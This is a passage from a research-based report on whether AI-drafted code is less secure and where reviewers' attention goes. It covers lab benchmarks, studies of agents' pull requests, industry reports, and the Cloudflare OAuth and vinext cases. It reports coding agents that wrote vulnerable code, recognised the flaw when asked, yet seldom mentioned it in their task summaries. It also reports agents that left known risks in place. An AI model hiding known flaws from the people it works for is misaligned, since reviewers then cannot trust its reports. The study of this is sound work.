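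Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.8-Max. That model also helped write the tests, but it ranked in the middle of the models tested, so there is little sign that this gave it an advantage.

Endor Labs, another security company, tests agents that use more recent models on code from real projects with known vulnerabilities. It reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote working code in 82.1% of the tasks and secure code in 34.1%, up from 70.9% and 23.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.2% working and 37.4% secure. Haynes argues that people still have to read every proposed change because they cannot tell in advance which ones are secure.

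Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to the code, so each score applies to a combination of model and tool. According to Endor Labs, Claude Fable 5 had an unremarkable score with one such tool, but its 29% with another, Cursor, was then the highest score on the company's list. None of these tests includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Copying errors that are already there

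Coding agents read the surrounding project before they write, so existing vulnerabilities can affect new code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026). They chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory error was possible and the project had similar code elsewhere. They made two copies of each project, one in which the similar code had the necessary safety check and one in which it didn't. An agent had to write the same missing code in both copies, and the researchers then ran the program on an input known to trigger the error.

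All five agents wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure. The share of secure answers fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. The other agents were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3.

The effect was much smaller when agents did not need to use the existing code. In 96 other tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM 5.3 each built a new web service in a project that already contained other services. The security tests included checks for whether users could do things they had no permission to do. Compared with building the service alone, insecure existing services lowered the share of results that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. Existing services with kinds of vulnerability that could not occur in the new service made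 little consistent difference.

The researchers also asked three agents "Does it contain any bugs?" about the vulnerable C and C++ code the agents had just written. On average, the agents identified the specific error 69.9% of the time, with GPT-6 Astra at 75.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.2%. When the researchers instead asked why the agents had written the code that way, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

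The agents rarely gave this information without being asked. When reporting a finished task, Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the possible error in 11.8% of its vulnerable answers, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A person who read only the agent's summary would therefore usually not know that anything was wrong.

Blain and Noiseux found a similar gap in older models, which, when asked to review their own code, recognised the flaw in 70 of 89 programs. Asking a model to review its code therefore seems worthwhile, though in both experiments the code was already known to be faulty. Finding and repairing flaws in a whole project appears to be harder, since the best agent in *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) succeeded in only 28.33% of the tasks.

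Asking for secure code in the original instructions reduced copying but did not stop it. With such a request, GPT-5.6 Sol's C and C++ code was secure every time when the similar code was secure, but only 68% of the time when the similar code was insecure. If this also happens in ordinary work, an error that a reviewer misses could be copied several times. The experiment covered only 20 places in five projects, and the researchers deliberately chose places with similar code to copy, so it cannot show how often that would happen.

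### Rules that nobody wrote down

The closest thing to a test of business logic (the rules specific to an application) is a study of whole applications, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. In it, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined 200 public web applications that people had built almost entirely with the coding tools Claude Code or Lovable. AI auditors searched for vulnerabilities, and two of the researchers checked each candidate and confirmed 1,186. Broken access control, which includes missing permission checks, was the largest category, with 28.6%. "Insecure design" made up only 5.2%.

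The paper also classifies the vulnerabilities by cause, and by this measure design may be a much larger problem. In 55.5% of cases, the agent broke a security rule that the user had never stated, such as a requirement for the server to check users' permissions. Another 14.7% came from insecure shortcuts meant for a demonstration, and 0.8% from insecure instructions. If all of these count as design flaws, their share is about 71% instead of 5.2%. But if an agent should know the unstated rules without being told, most of these vulnerabilities are errors in the code.

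Other cases were clearly implementation logic errors. In one application, an agent made some new functions check for an access key but left 11 older ones unprotected. In another, the login code let in anybody who entered a registered email address. The code contained a note to add password checking later, but the application went online before that was done.

Deng and colleagues then tested whether current agents would repeat the mistakes. They took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the error, and asked an agent to write the same feature. They did this 1,680 times, using three versions of GPT-5.6 and several kinds of instruction. The vulnerability returned in 25.8% of runs. In about a fifth of those runs, the agent had recognised the risk but still left the vulnerability in the code.

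With a short instruction, the mid-range version, GPT-5.6 Terra, repeated the vulnerability in 25.7% of runs. Asking for production-ready code lowered the rate to 11.0%. A detailed prompt with technical instructions raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions literally and relied less on its own judgement about security. This is a problem for engineers who want to review plans instead of code, because a longer plan may not make the software safer unless it also includes the security rules.

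Tests of small functions mostly find local coding errors because those are the errors such tests can detect. When agents write larger pieces of software, they still often make local errors, but they do even worse at supplying rules that the description leaves out. An expert might notice a missing rule while reading the plan, so these results partly support moving attention to the design. They also support reading the code, because an agent can forget a rule that is in the plan, or misuse memory or a library in dangerous ways that no plan would mention.

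The tests provide much less evidence about whether AI is good at design. In most of them, the researchers decided what to build and the model only wrote the code. Design flaws could be rare in these results because few researchers asked AI to design anything.

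## Records of AI-written changes in real projects

The records of real projects contain code that people submitted and often accepted, along with reviewers' comments and when they made them. These records are a better guide than laboratory tests to what reaches users, but researchers first have to work out which code AI wrote.

Some coding agents sign the commits (saved changes) they help write, but the signature can be missing, and code pasted from a chatbot never had one. To build *LLMVul* (2026), a collection of AI-written functions in C and C++, researchers searched about 321,000 commits for signatures and phrases such as "copilot suggested", and only 2.2% matched. Google says that nearly 75% of its new code is AI-generated. The two figures cover different programmers and periods, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a lot of AI-written code in public projects is unmarked. *AI-Generated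 Code Issues* (2026) searched for messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot", a method that finds only the errors somebody noticed and blamed on AI.

Studies usually count unmarked AI code as human-written. Suppose AI code has three times as many flaws per line as human code, and half of the code counted as human is unmarked AI code. The code counted as human then has twice as many flaws per line as actual human code, so the study reports a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3. If AI code had fewer flaws than human code, the mixing would make that difference look smaller too.

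*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, found that human bug fixes followed AI agents' commits less often than chance would predict. The paper suggests that developers give agents a disproportionate share of bug fixes and maintenance. If so, agents' records partly reflect the tasks they are given.

### Two companies with opposite results on logic errors

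Apiiro's *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports on several thousand developers at Fortune 50 companies. With AI assistants, logic bugs fell by more than 60% and trivial syntax errors by 76%. But architectural design flaws rose by 153%, and privilege escalation paths, which let users gain powers they should not have, rose by 322%. If these figures are right, experts should probably spend more time on design.

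By contrast, CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) found that in 470 pull requests from open-source projects, logic and correctness errors were 75% more common when AI had helped to write the code. Somebody has to read the code to find such errors. Within that category, algorithm and business-logic errors appeared more than twice as often, according to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*.

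| | Apiiro | CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Code examined | Tens of thousands of code stores at very large companies | 320 pull requests with signs of AI co-authorship and 150 without |
| Logic errors | Down more than 60% | Up 75% |
| Security | Design flaws up 153%, privilege-escalation paths up 322% | Issues up to 2.74 times as common |
| Unit | Not stated | Issues per pull request |
| What the company sells | A tool that checks changes against a system's architecture | An AI reviewer for pull requests |

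Apiiro doesn't define a "logic bug" or a "design flaw", and it doesn't say whether its percentages refer to total numbers or to rates. The difference matters because it also reports that developers with AI made three to four times as many commits. If the total number of design flaws rose by 153%, the number per commit fell by 16% to 37%, but if the number per line rose by 153%, AI made the designs much worse.

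Apiiro also says that security findings of all kinds rose tenfold. If it calculated every figure the same way, the number of design flaws grew far more slowly than the number of other security problems, and their share of the total fell by about three quarters. That would fit poorly with the company's message that AI replaces shallow errors with deep ones.

CodeRabbit at least states its unit, issues per pull request, but this measure doesn't account for length. Pull requests written with AI tend to be longer, which leaves more room for errors, so part of the 75% may come from their size. CodeRabbit also acknowledges that it could not confirm who wrote each pull request, and assumed that people wrote those with no sign of AI.

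Apiiro and CodeRabbit may disagree partly because they saw many of the same errors but classified them differently. Apiiro describes a pull request that changed an authorisation header, the data one part of a system sends to another to prove that it may make a request. The change covered several services but missed one. The plan was presumably to update all of them, so this was an implementation logic error. Yet Apiiro lists "broken auth flows" among its architectural problems, and CodeRabbit might have counted the same omission under business logic or security.

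Each company reports a rise in the kind of error its own product looks for. This doesn't prove bias, since a company may build a product because it has seen the problem. To settle the conflict, someone would have to apply the same definitions to both samples, but Apiiro's sample is private code. Until that is done, neither percentage is a good reason to read designs instead of code, or the reverse. Both companies agree that errors involving logins and permissions became more common, which fits the laboratory finding that agents often fail to restrict an action to permitted users.

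### Simple weaknesses in agents' pull requests

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) wrote 33,596 of them, and people wrote 4,027 in projects that also received pull requests from agents. He searched the lines added in 8,933 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests for text patterns that suggest one of eight weaknesses, such as a password written into the program.

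At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Comparing eight types of weakness separately is likely to produce a difference by chance, so Kraishan applied a statistical correction. After the correction, no type was more common in the agents' code, and two were less common: passwords and similar secrets (0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of human ones) and commands that run text as code (0.2% and 0.8%).

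These numbers are small; the 0.8% is about ten human pull requests. Weak encryption and cross-site scripting appeared somewhat more often in agents' code, but too rarely to rule out chance. The result therefore doesn't establish that agents and people make each of these mistakes equally often.

All eight weaknesses are also local coding errors. A text search cannot find a reset link that works twice or a missing permission check, so the study provides almost no evidence about errors in implementation logic or design. Even simple searches can produce many false matches. An early pattern for unsafe file paths matched ordinary import statements and inflated the count about 150-fold before Kraishan fixed it.

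The pooled result mostly reflects Codex, which wrote 59% of the agents' pull requests in this part of the study. A suspicious pattern appeared in 2.5% of Codex's pull requests and 9.5% of Claude Code's. But Claude Code's pull requests were also larger, typically changing 495 lines compared with 52 for a person's. Per line changed, the difference in suspicious patterns between Claude Code and people was negligible.

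Kraishan also looked for reverts, in which a project undoes an earlier change, a measure that in principle includes logic errors. Within 90 days of merging, reverts followed 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for the other three agents did not differ clearly from the human rate. But projects revert only the mistakes they notice, and a security flaw that causes no visible trouble could easily survive for 90 days, as many did for years in the cryptographic libraries. The search also looked only for revert messages about the file that each pull request had changed most, so it may have counted some reverts of other people's changes.

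### Code that agents wrote almost entirely

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the guesswork about authorship by using records from developers who had installed a tool that logs their conversations with coding agents and tracks who wrote each line. The collection first appeared in April 2026, and by September it contained almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code the developer kept, which the researchers call vibe coding. In another 25%, the developer wrote all the code and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code.

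The researchers ran Semgrep, a static-analysis tool, on each project before and after every commit and counted the new security findings. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines, about 3.8 times the rate for commits that people wrote alone (0.12). Commits that people and agents wrote together added 0.15.

A single rule produced 33% of all the findings, which is one reason for caution. It flags automated build scripts that fetch someone else's tool by a version label, because the tool's owner could later attach that label to different code. This is a real risk but not an error in the program's own logic. Without these findings, the ratio could be higher or lower than 3.8. Another 13% came from a rule about JavaScript file paths, and the rest included SQL injection and other ways for input to run as a command.

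The researchers' averages may also make people's code look safer per line than it was. All commits together averaged 0.13 findings per 1,000 lines, barely above the human-only rate. If that average covers the same commits, vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of the added lines, even though vibe coding made up 41% of the sessions, and the remaining commits must have been very large on average. Some may have added copied libraries or data files, which contain thousands of lines that no one wrote for the project and few that Semgrep would flag.

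Baumann and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict Kraishan's. Semgrep checks for many more weaknesses than his eight patterns, and the agents in his data were up to about 20 months older. His pull requests also went to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks), where programmers know that others may inspect their work, while many SWE-chat developers may have been working on their own projects. Both results, like Veracode's pass rates, are mainly about local coding errors, so they don't show whether AI makes more of the errors that only a careful reader would find.

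### Known vulnerabilities traced to AI

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts from vulnerabilities that have already been reported. For each one, the laboratory's software looks for the commit that fixed it, traces the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them, and checks that commit for an AI signature. The laboratory then uses a language model to assess whether the commit caused the vulnerability. By 24 March 2026, the radar listed 78 vulnerabilities linked to AI-written code, 43 of them critical or high severity. The number disclosed each month rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

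The software had scanned 46,831 security advisories by then. The confirmed cases made up about 0.2% of them, but this probably understates AI's share, because only 24% of the advisories came with a fix that the software could trace. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register that his team "could not detect AI involvement" in the other cases, but that they were not necessarily human-written. He gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that appears to be largely AI-written. It had more than 300 advisories, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 because most traces of AI were gone. From projects like this, he estimated that the true total was five to ten times the 74 cases then confirmed, or roughly 370 to 740. That estimate depends on how typical OpenClaw is, which is unknown.

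The monthly rise is also hard to interpret. It could reflect a decline in the quality of AI-written code, but AI was certainly writing more code, and vulnerability searches or agents' signatures may have become more common.

Tracing works least well for omissions. When a programmer adds a missing permission check, the fix may consist entirely of new lines, leaving no faulty line to trace. The software can then only estimate the error's origin from nearby code. The register may therefore undercount some of the errors that reviewers are most likely to miss.

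The ten newest entries in late March give some idea of what the register contains, though five of them concern OpenClaw. Three of the ten describe flaws that let people do things they had no permission to do. In one, OpenClaw could be set to accept messages only from listed users, but it accepted everyone if the list was empty. The setting was sensible but the code mishandled an empty list, so this was an implementation logic error. In another, OpenClaw compared its list of permitted users with display names, which anyone can change, instead of fixed identity numbers. Other entries were closer to local coding errors, such as an unsafe file path.

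Ten entries are too few to show how common each type is. The register also doesn't record whether anyone reviewed the code, so an entry could be an error that an expert missed or one that no expert reviewed.

### Do agents' security changes get stricter review?

Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, used the same collection of agents' pull requests as Kraishan. They searched for security-related words, read the 2,598 matches and kept 1,293 whose main purpose was security, such as fixing a vulnerability or adding a login feature. Projects merged 61.5% of these, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests. The security-related ones typically took 3.9 hours to close and drew an average of 2.5 comments, while the others typically took about seven minutes and drew an average of 1.0.

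The researchers conclude that people examine agents' security work more closely. That may be true, but the security-related pull requests were also much larger, averaging 5,301 changed lines compared with 1,556 for the others. Dividing comments by lines gives about 0.5 per 1,000 lines for security-related changes and 0.6 for the others, so by that measure security-related code received slightly less attention. But a few enormous pull requests can distort such averages.

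Most of the difference in merge rates between security-related and other pull requests disappeared when Siddiq and colleagues compared those with descriptions of similar length. Projects accepted security-related pull requests less often only when the description was longer than 69 words, at 53.4% compared with 60.2% for the others. Security-related pull requests with descriptions this long also took longer to close, typically 16.5 hours compared with 5.7.

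The mix of agents also affects the gap in merge rates. Codex wrote 65% of all the pull requests in the collection, and people merged most of its work within minutes, but it wrote few that concerned security. The "other" group therefore contains far more of Codex's easily accepted changes. A rough correction using each agent's own merge rates shrinks the gap from 15.8 percentage points to about 3.6. It assumes that the other pull requests came from the same mix of agents as the security-related ones, in which case projects would have merged about 65% of them.

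The gap was 4.3 points for pull requests that people wrote in the same projects. Siddiq and colleagues calculate that security lowers acceptance 3.7 times as much for agents as for people, but after this correction the effect looks about the same for both.

Closing times and merge rates cannot both be good guides to reviewers' attention, because they lead to opposite conclusions about security-related pull requests. Agents' requests typically closed in 3.9 hours and people's in seven, so if a longer wait means more careful reading, reviewers read the agents' work less carefully. But the agents' requests were also merged less often, which suggests the opposite if a low merge rate means careful reading.

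Codex is the extreme case, with security-related pull requests that typically closed in about four minutes. Projects merged 86.6% of those that closed. Kraishan had review records for only 5.4% of all Codex pull requests. Nobody can check much security code in four minutes, but the person who asked Codex for the change may have read it before the pull request existed, and the project's records would not show that.

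### What people and AI reviewers comment on

What reviewers comment on can indicate what they were thinking about. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) examined 278,790 conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each conversation began with a comment on a block of changed code. A language model sorted these first comments into nine types, and its choices agreed well with a researcher's on a sample of 383.

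More than 95% of AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements to the code or pointed out defects. About half of human reviewers' comments suggested improvements. Human reviewers also asked about tests, explained how the project worked, and often asked questions to understand a change, such as why the author had removed something. Questions to understand a change made up 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% of their comments on agents' code.

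Reviewers asked fewer questions about the purpose of a change when an agent had written it, whereas they might have asked more if AI drafting had led them to think more about design. But a reviewer may see little point in asking an agent for its reasons, or may already know the purpose from having written its instructions. The study also left out comments on a pull request as a whole, where people would naturally discuss its design. Only 6,519 of the conversations, a small share, began with a person reviewing an agent's code.

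Human reviews of agent-written code had 11.8% more comments than human reviews of human-written code. Zhong and colleagues regard this as an extra burden on reviewers, but some of the additional comments came from the agents. In one conversation, an agent offered to create a pull request but could not, and the exchange continued until the reviewer complained. This took up the reviewer's time without anyone reading more code.

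AI reviewers wrote about seven times as much per line of code as people did, but more than 85% of the conversations they started ended with no reply. Programmers adopted 16.6% of the specific changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. An unanswered comment may still have been useful, since a programmer can fix a problem without replying. But given these figures, it is unsafe to treat an AI reviewer's comment as evidence that a person looked at the line.

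Baumann and colleagues' session logs contain more direct evidence that people pay attention to design when they work with agents. Some agents present a plan before they start to write code. The step that ends this planning stage made up only 0.1% of the agents' actions, but it was the last step before 14.7% of users' interruptions. Some developers evidently read the plan and stopped the agent when they disliked it. However, presenting a plan invites an interruption in a way that writing a line of code does not. The logs also cover no earlier period without agents, so they cannot show that attention to design has increased.

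### More code for each reviewer

Companies' internal records do allow a comparison over time. The *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) by Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Faros' previous report, from July 2025, is evidently the source of the figures Ankit Jain used to argue that people cannot keep up with AI.

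| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Lines changed per pull request | +51.3% |
| Review comments per pull request | +25% |
| Average time in review | +199.6% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |

The first two rows together imply that each developer merged about 76% more changed lines (1.162 × 1.513 ≈ 1.76). Unless review hours rose by as much, each line got less review time. Comments rose more slowly than lines, so comments per line fell by about 17%. Comments per line from people probably fell further, because AI agents now review a quarter of the pull requests and Faros did not separate their comments from people's. This is reasonable evidence of dilution, but the figures are approximate because Faros may have calculated the rows from different sets of teams.

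Most of the increase in review time must be time spent waiting, though Faros takes it to mean that reviewers are working harder, which would be evidence against dilution. If the average time in review measured reading, someone who used to spend five hours a week reviewing would now need more than 17. Faros took these times from task-tracking software, which records when a task enters and leaves the review stage, so they include any nights and weekends. The typical wait before a review began also rose, by 156.6%.

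Faros reports a 31.3% increase in unreviewed merges but doesn't give the starting point, and it is unclear whether their number rose or their share of all merges. If the share rose, a team that used to merge 3% of its pull requests without review would now merge about 4% that way, and a team that used to merge 30% would now merge about 39%. When nobody reviewed the code, experts gave the implementation no attention at the review stage, but the records don't show whether they spent that time on the design, other code or something else.

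Faros also reports that incidents, meaning failures in working systems, rose by 242.7% per pull request. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Monthly incidents rose by only 57.9%, which would mean that the number of pull requests fell by more than half, yet merges per developer increased. The measures probably come from different groups of companies. Faros has not yet tested how much of the increase is due to larger pull requests, and it doesn't say how many incidents involved security.

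Apiiro found the opposite trend in the number of pull requests, which fell by nearly a third among developers who used AI. But it agrees that each pull request became larger and touched more files. This could be a problem because, in the earlier research on human-written code, reviewers were less likely to comment on any particular file as the number of files grew.

### Why the records cannot settle where attention went

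The records support the idea that attention is being diluted better than the idea that it is shifting. In Faros's teams, code has grown faster than comments, and some of it is merged without review. To detect a shift, researchers would also need to measure how much time the same people spent on design before and after they adopted AI, which none of these studies did. Teams may be both shifting and diluting their attention, as OpenAI's team did when it stopped requiring people to read pull requests, but the project records would look much the same if only dilution had occurred.

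The number of comments is a poor measure of how closely reviewers read, because a reviewer who studies 200 lines and finds nothing wrong may leave the same record as one who approves them unread. Reviewers also comment more when the code is worse, even if they are no more attentive. The eye-tracking experiments could detect the extra time reviewers spent on code with an AI label, even if that time produced no comments.

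Delays have the same weakness, and AI may be making both measures less reliable. Developers increasingly read code during their conversation with the agent, before there is a pull request to comment on. Agents' session logs capture more of this stage. They show, for example, that developers kept 65.0% of the lines the agent had written in vibe-coding sessions, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could mean the code was better or that people checked it less. Their logs contain every instruction a developer typed, but not how long the developer spent reading the agent's responses.

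## Three cases: a login library, a web framework and a price feed

Most project records don't show what a reviewer was thinking about. But for a few errors in AI-assisted software, programmers published their instructions to the AI, explained the mistake afterwards or argued about it in public, so readers can trace the error from the plan to its discovery. Two of the three cases here come from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, and the third comes from Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service.

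### A login library that experts reviewed

OAuth is a standard that lets people give a program access to an account without telling it their password. Suppose a bank's customer wants a budgeting app to see her transactions. The app sends her browser to the bank's login server with the app's ID and a redirect address, where the server should send her afterward. After she logs in and agrees, the server sends her browser to that address with a one-time code. The app then exchanges the code for a token that lets it read her transactions.

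An attacker who could substitute his own redirect address would receive the code. Each app therefore registers its permitted addresses in advance. The server has to check the address against that list before it sends the code and again when someone exchanges the code for a token. Cloudflare's library for building such servers, which Cloudflare (2025) labelled "very new, prerelease software" that March, made only the second check, when an attacker could already have the code.

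Cloudflare disclosed the flaw, CVE-2025-4143, on 1 May 2025. According to the advisory, which appears in OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), an attack could work only if the victim had approved an app before and then visited a malicious website, and if the server approved returning apps automatically, as many do. The severity score was 6.0 out of 10, or "medium". MITRE's official record, *Missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on the day of disclosure.

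Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the library. Kenton Varda, the lead engineer of Cloudflare's platform for running customers' programs, expected at first to laugh at terrible code, and was shocked when it looked good. He denied that it was vibe-coded. "Every line was thoroughly reviewed and cross-referenced with relevant RFCs", the documents that define internet standards, he wrote in the project's introductory file, which gregorywegory quoted on the forum Hacker News. People also wrote some of the code. Another forum user, infinitebattery, quoted a commit message in which an engineer reported fixing a bug by hand after Claude repeatedly failed to.

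The engineers published their instructions to Claude in the commit history, which shows that they caught at least one serious flaw by reading the code. One engineer wanted the library to encrypt some stored information about each user so that only someone with a valid token could read it. A user may have several tokens over time, so his design encrypted the information once and stored a separately encrypted copy of the key for each token.

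Claude locked each key with a hash of the token, a scrambled number that is practically impossible to turn back into the token. But the library already used the same hash as the token's ID and stored it beside the locked key, so anyone who obtained the database could have unlocked every key in it. The engineer noticed this and told Claude to calculate the two values differently. Claude then chose a deliberately slow method designed for weak passwords. The engineer replaced that too, because tokens are already too hard to guess and don't need that protection.

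This was an implementation logic error. The design was sound, and a test that stored data and read it back would have passed. Someone who reviewed only the plan could not have found the error, and someone who read the code without much knowledge of cryptography probably wouldn't have either.

Reading the code also improved the design. When the engineer read Claude's first attempt at the encryption, he realised that an existing function could no longer return the encrypted information, which he had overlooked. People who propose reviewing plans instead of code tend to assume that they can finish thinking about the design before the code exists, which wasn't possible here.

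The missing redirect check was also an implementation logic error, because the OAuth standard requires the check and the author intended to include it. According to the advisory, he was "well-aware of this requirement" and thought about it a lot while designing the library, but "somehow, forgot to actually make sure the check was in the code".

This is close to what people fear from AI drafting, but if Varda's account is right, experts read every line, compared the code with the standard, and still missed a basic omission. The Chromium OS reviewers' record on unchecked input suggests that reviewers had this difficulty before AI too.

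The review may not have been as thorough as Varda described. On the first day, one developer made 21 changes directly to the main copy of the code with no sign of a review, though someone may have reviewed them later. An outside OAuth specialist looked through the library and noticed that its token IDs were slightly less random than they should be, a well-known kind of mistake that seems to have been there since Claude's first version. He didn't think attackers could exploit it, but he thought the tests were far too limited for such a sensitive program. He was most immediately suspicious of a setting that let scripts on any website read the server's responses, which people had chosen, according to the commit history.

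Haste could also explain the omission. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), Varda said he built the library in a few days with AI and estimated that it would have taken weeks or even months by hand. In a Hacker News discussion with srhtftw, he said he had worked heavily on the library on about five separate days and that it was not his main task. A programmer who spends weeks writing a login server by hand has more chances to remember a missing check. But the omission might have happened in any project that its author had to fit around a demanding job.

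Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* offers another explanation. Reviewers have to build a detailed understanding of AI-written code, and the next prompt may then change much of that code. This sounds plausible, but Ory works in the same field as the library and has an interest in discouraging companies from generating their own login code. The article also calls the library's problems "fundamental design flaws". That description doesn't fit the redirect check, which the library's author had included in his design.

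The author's account also suggests that thinking hard about the check may have made him feel he had already dealt with it. If so, his attention to the design would have directly caused him to overlook the code. But this is a guess about one person's memory, and programmers who write every line themselves also forget things they meant to do. The outside specialist recalled that his former employer's OAuth software had hundreds of security bugs despite extremely careful expert review and huge numbers of automated tests.

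### A web framework that almost nobody read

Cloudflare's next well-known experiment, vinext, came much closer to the arrangement people worry about. Cloudflare announced it in February 2026 as a replacement for Next.js, a popular framework of ready-made code on which programmers build websites. Vinext lets programmers run Next.js applications more easily on Cloudflare's platform. Vercel, which maintains Next.js, makes money by hosting sites built with it and competes with Cloudflare in that business.

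Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, directed the work. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, he says he spent a couple of hours with Claude deciding what to build, in what order and with which main components. He then gave it one task at a time. Claude wrote the code and the tests, and the code was merged if the tests passed. AI agents reviewed the pull requests, and other agents responded to the reviews. The project took more than 800 sessions and cost about $1,100 in AI use.

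After writing a plan, Faulkner regularly corrected Claude when it confidently built something that did not match the real Next.js, and he used a browser tool to check how pages behaved. But Cloudflare openly said that people had not read most of the code, answering "Who is reviewing this code?" with "Mostly nobody" in the introductory file for *vinext*.

They could hardly have done otherwise in the time available. *The Pulse*, in Gergely's newsletter for software engineers, reported that vinext had about 67,000 lines of code. Someone who spent eight hours a day for a week just reading it would have had about three seconds per line. A developer quoted in InfoQ's *Cloudflare Releases Experimental Next.js Alternative Built with AI Assistance* (2026) said, "A week means no one has actually gone through the code".

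Cloudflare relied mainly on tests. It had more than 1,700 tests of individual parts and 380 browser tests of whole pages, some of them copied from Next.js's own test suite. These were a good way to check whether vinext behaved like Next.js in ordinary use.

Security researchers found problems within days. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said his company had privately reported seven flaws to Cloudflare, two critical and two high-severity, according to BestHub's *Vercel Uncovers 7 Vulnerabilities in Cloudflare’s New Framework*. Hacktron, which sells AI security testing, ran its tool on the code overnight and got 45 findings. One of its researchers confirmed 24 by hand, according to Hacktron's *vinext* (2026).

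Adding the two lists would count a few flaws twice, because Vercel and Hacktron both found them. Several of Hacktron's 24 findings also share a cause. Hacktron rates four of the 24 as critical, seven as high and five as low or informational, but warns that its tool often misjudges severity. The number of separate serious mistakes was therefore well below 24.

Many of the flaws arose where components met. The worst could give one visitor another visitor's login session. vinext kept information about each visitor's request in separate storage, but when that storage was unavailable, as it was by default on Cloudflare's platform, all requests shared one space, and information from simultaneous requests could get mixed up. The tests passed because they sent only one request at a time.

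In another case, one component checked whether a visitor had logged in and a second chose which page to send, but the two interpreted web addresses differently. An attacker could write the address of a private page in a form that the second component recognised as private but the first did not. According to Hacktron, each component's code was correct by itself.

vinext could also store one user's private data and send it to everyone else who asked for the same page. Next.js avoids this with a rule that keeps responses to logged-in users out of shared storage. Hacktron says the rule grew out of past incidents and appears in neither the documentation nor the tests. Claude was rebuilding Next.js from those two sources, so nothing told it that the rule existed. Lopopolo's interviewer had worried about the same loss when OpenAI's team replaced public libraries with its own versions.

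These flaws are hard to classify. They could all count as implementation logic errors, because vinext was supposed to behave like Next.js and its code didn't. But the login bypass also looks like a design flaw. Next.js interprets each address once and passes the result along, whereas vinext had five separate entry points for requests, and an expert who examined that structure could have asked whether every component would use the same address. Faulkner was responsible for the architecture, though he hasn't said whether he or Claude chose this part of it.

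A reviewer who read each file carefully might have missed the problems between components, because the code in each file looked reasonable. A security expert who spent longer on the architecture might have found more of them. The case therefore isn't clear evidence for reading code over reviewing designs.

Other evidence makes it hard to blame the flaws on AI drafting alone. Cloudflare labelled vinext experimental and said it had not tried it with meaningful traffic. Hacktron, despite its interest in alarming customers about AI-written code, said that first versions written by people are "just as fragile". Vercel had an even clearer interest in finding fault, but Gergely considered its criticism fair because Cloudflare's leaders had promoted vinext as if it were mature. Cloudflare's announcement mentioned customers "running it in production", but its example was a test version of a US government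 site.

The original framework had security problems too. When researchers disclosed a group of vulnerabilities in React and Next.js in May 2026, vinext's latest release was not vulnerable to any of them, according to Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026). This doesn't mean that vinext was safer overall, because the researchers had looked for flaws in React and Next.js, and a program with a different structure will avoid some of those flaws and have others of its own.

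Cloudflare later gave people a larger role in review. A newer version of the project's README, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *vinext*, says people review each pull request before it is merged, "focused on behavior, structure, and long-term direction". Agents do much of the detailed checking, and tests are still the main safeguard. So even after the security reports, Cloudflare's reviewers concentrated more on structure than on individual lines.

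vinext reached its first beta release about 20 weeks after the announcement, according to ITWriting's *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1*. Cloudflare now recommends it as the default way to run Next.js applications on its platform. Cloudflare hasn't published a comparison of how many vulnerabilities its reviewers caught before and after the change, which would be very useful evidence.

### A missing multiplication at Moonwell

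Moonwell lends digital money through smart contracts. Borrowers deposit tokens as security, and if the deposit's value falls too far, anyone may repay some of the loan and take the deposit at a discount. The contracts get each token's price from an oracle, a service that supplies prices to such programs.

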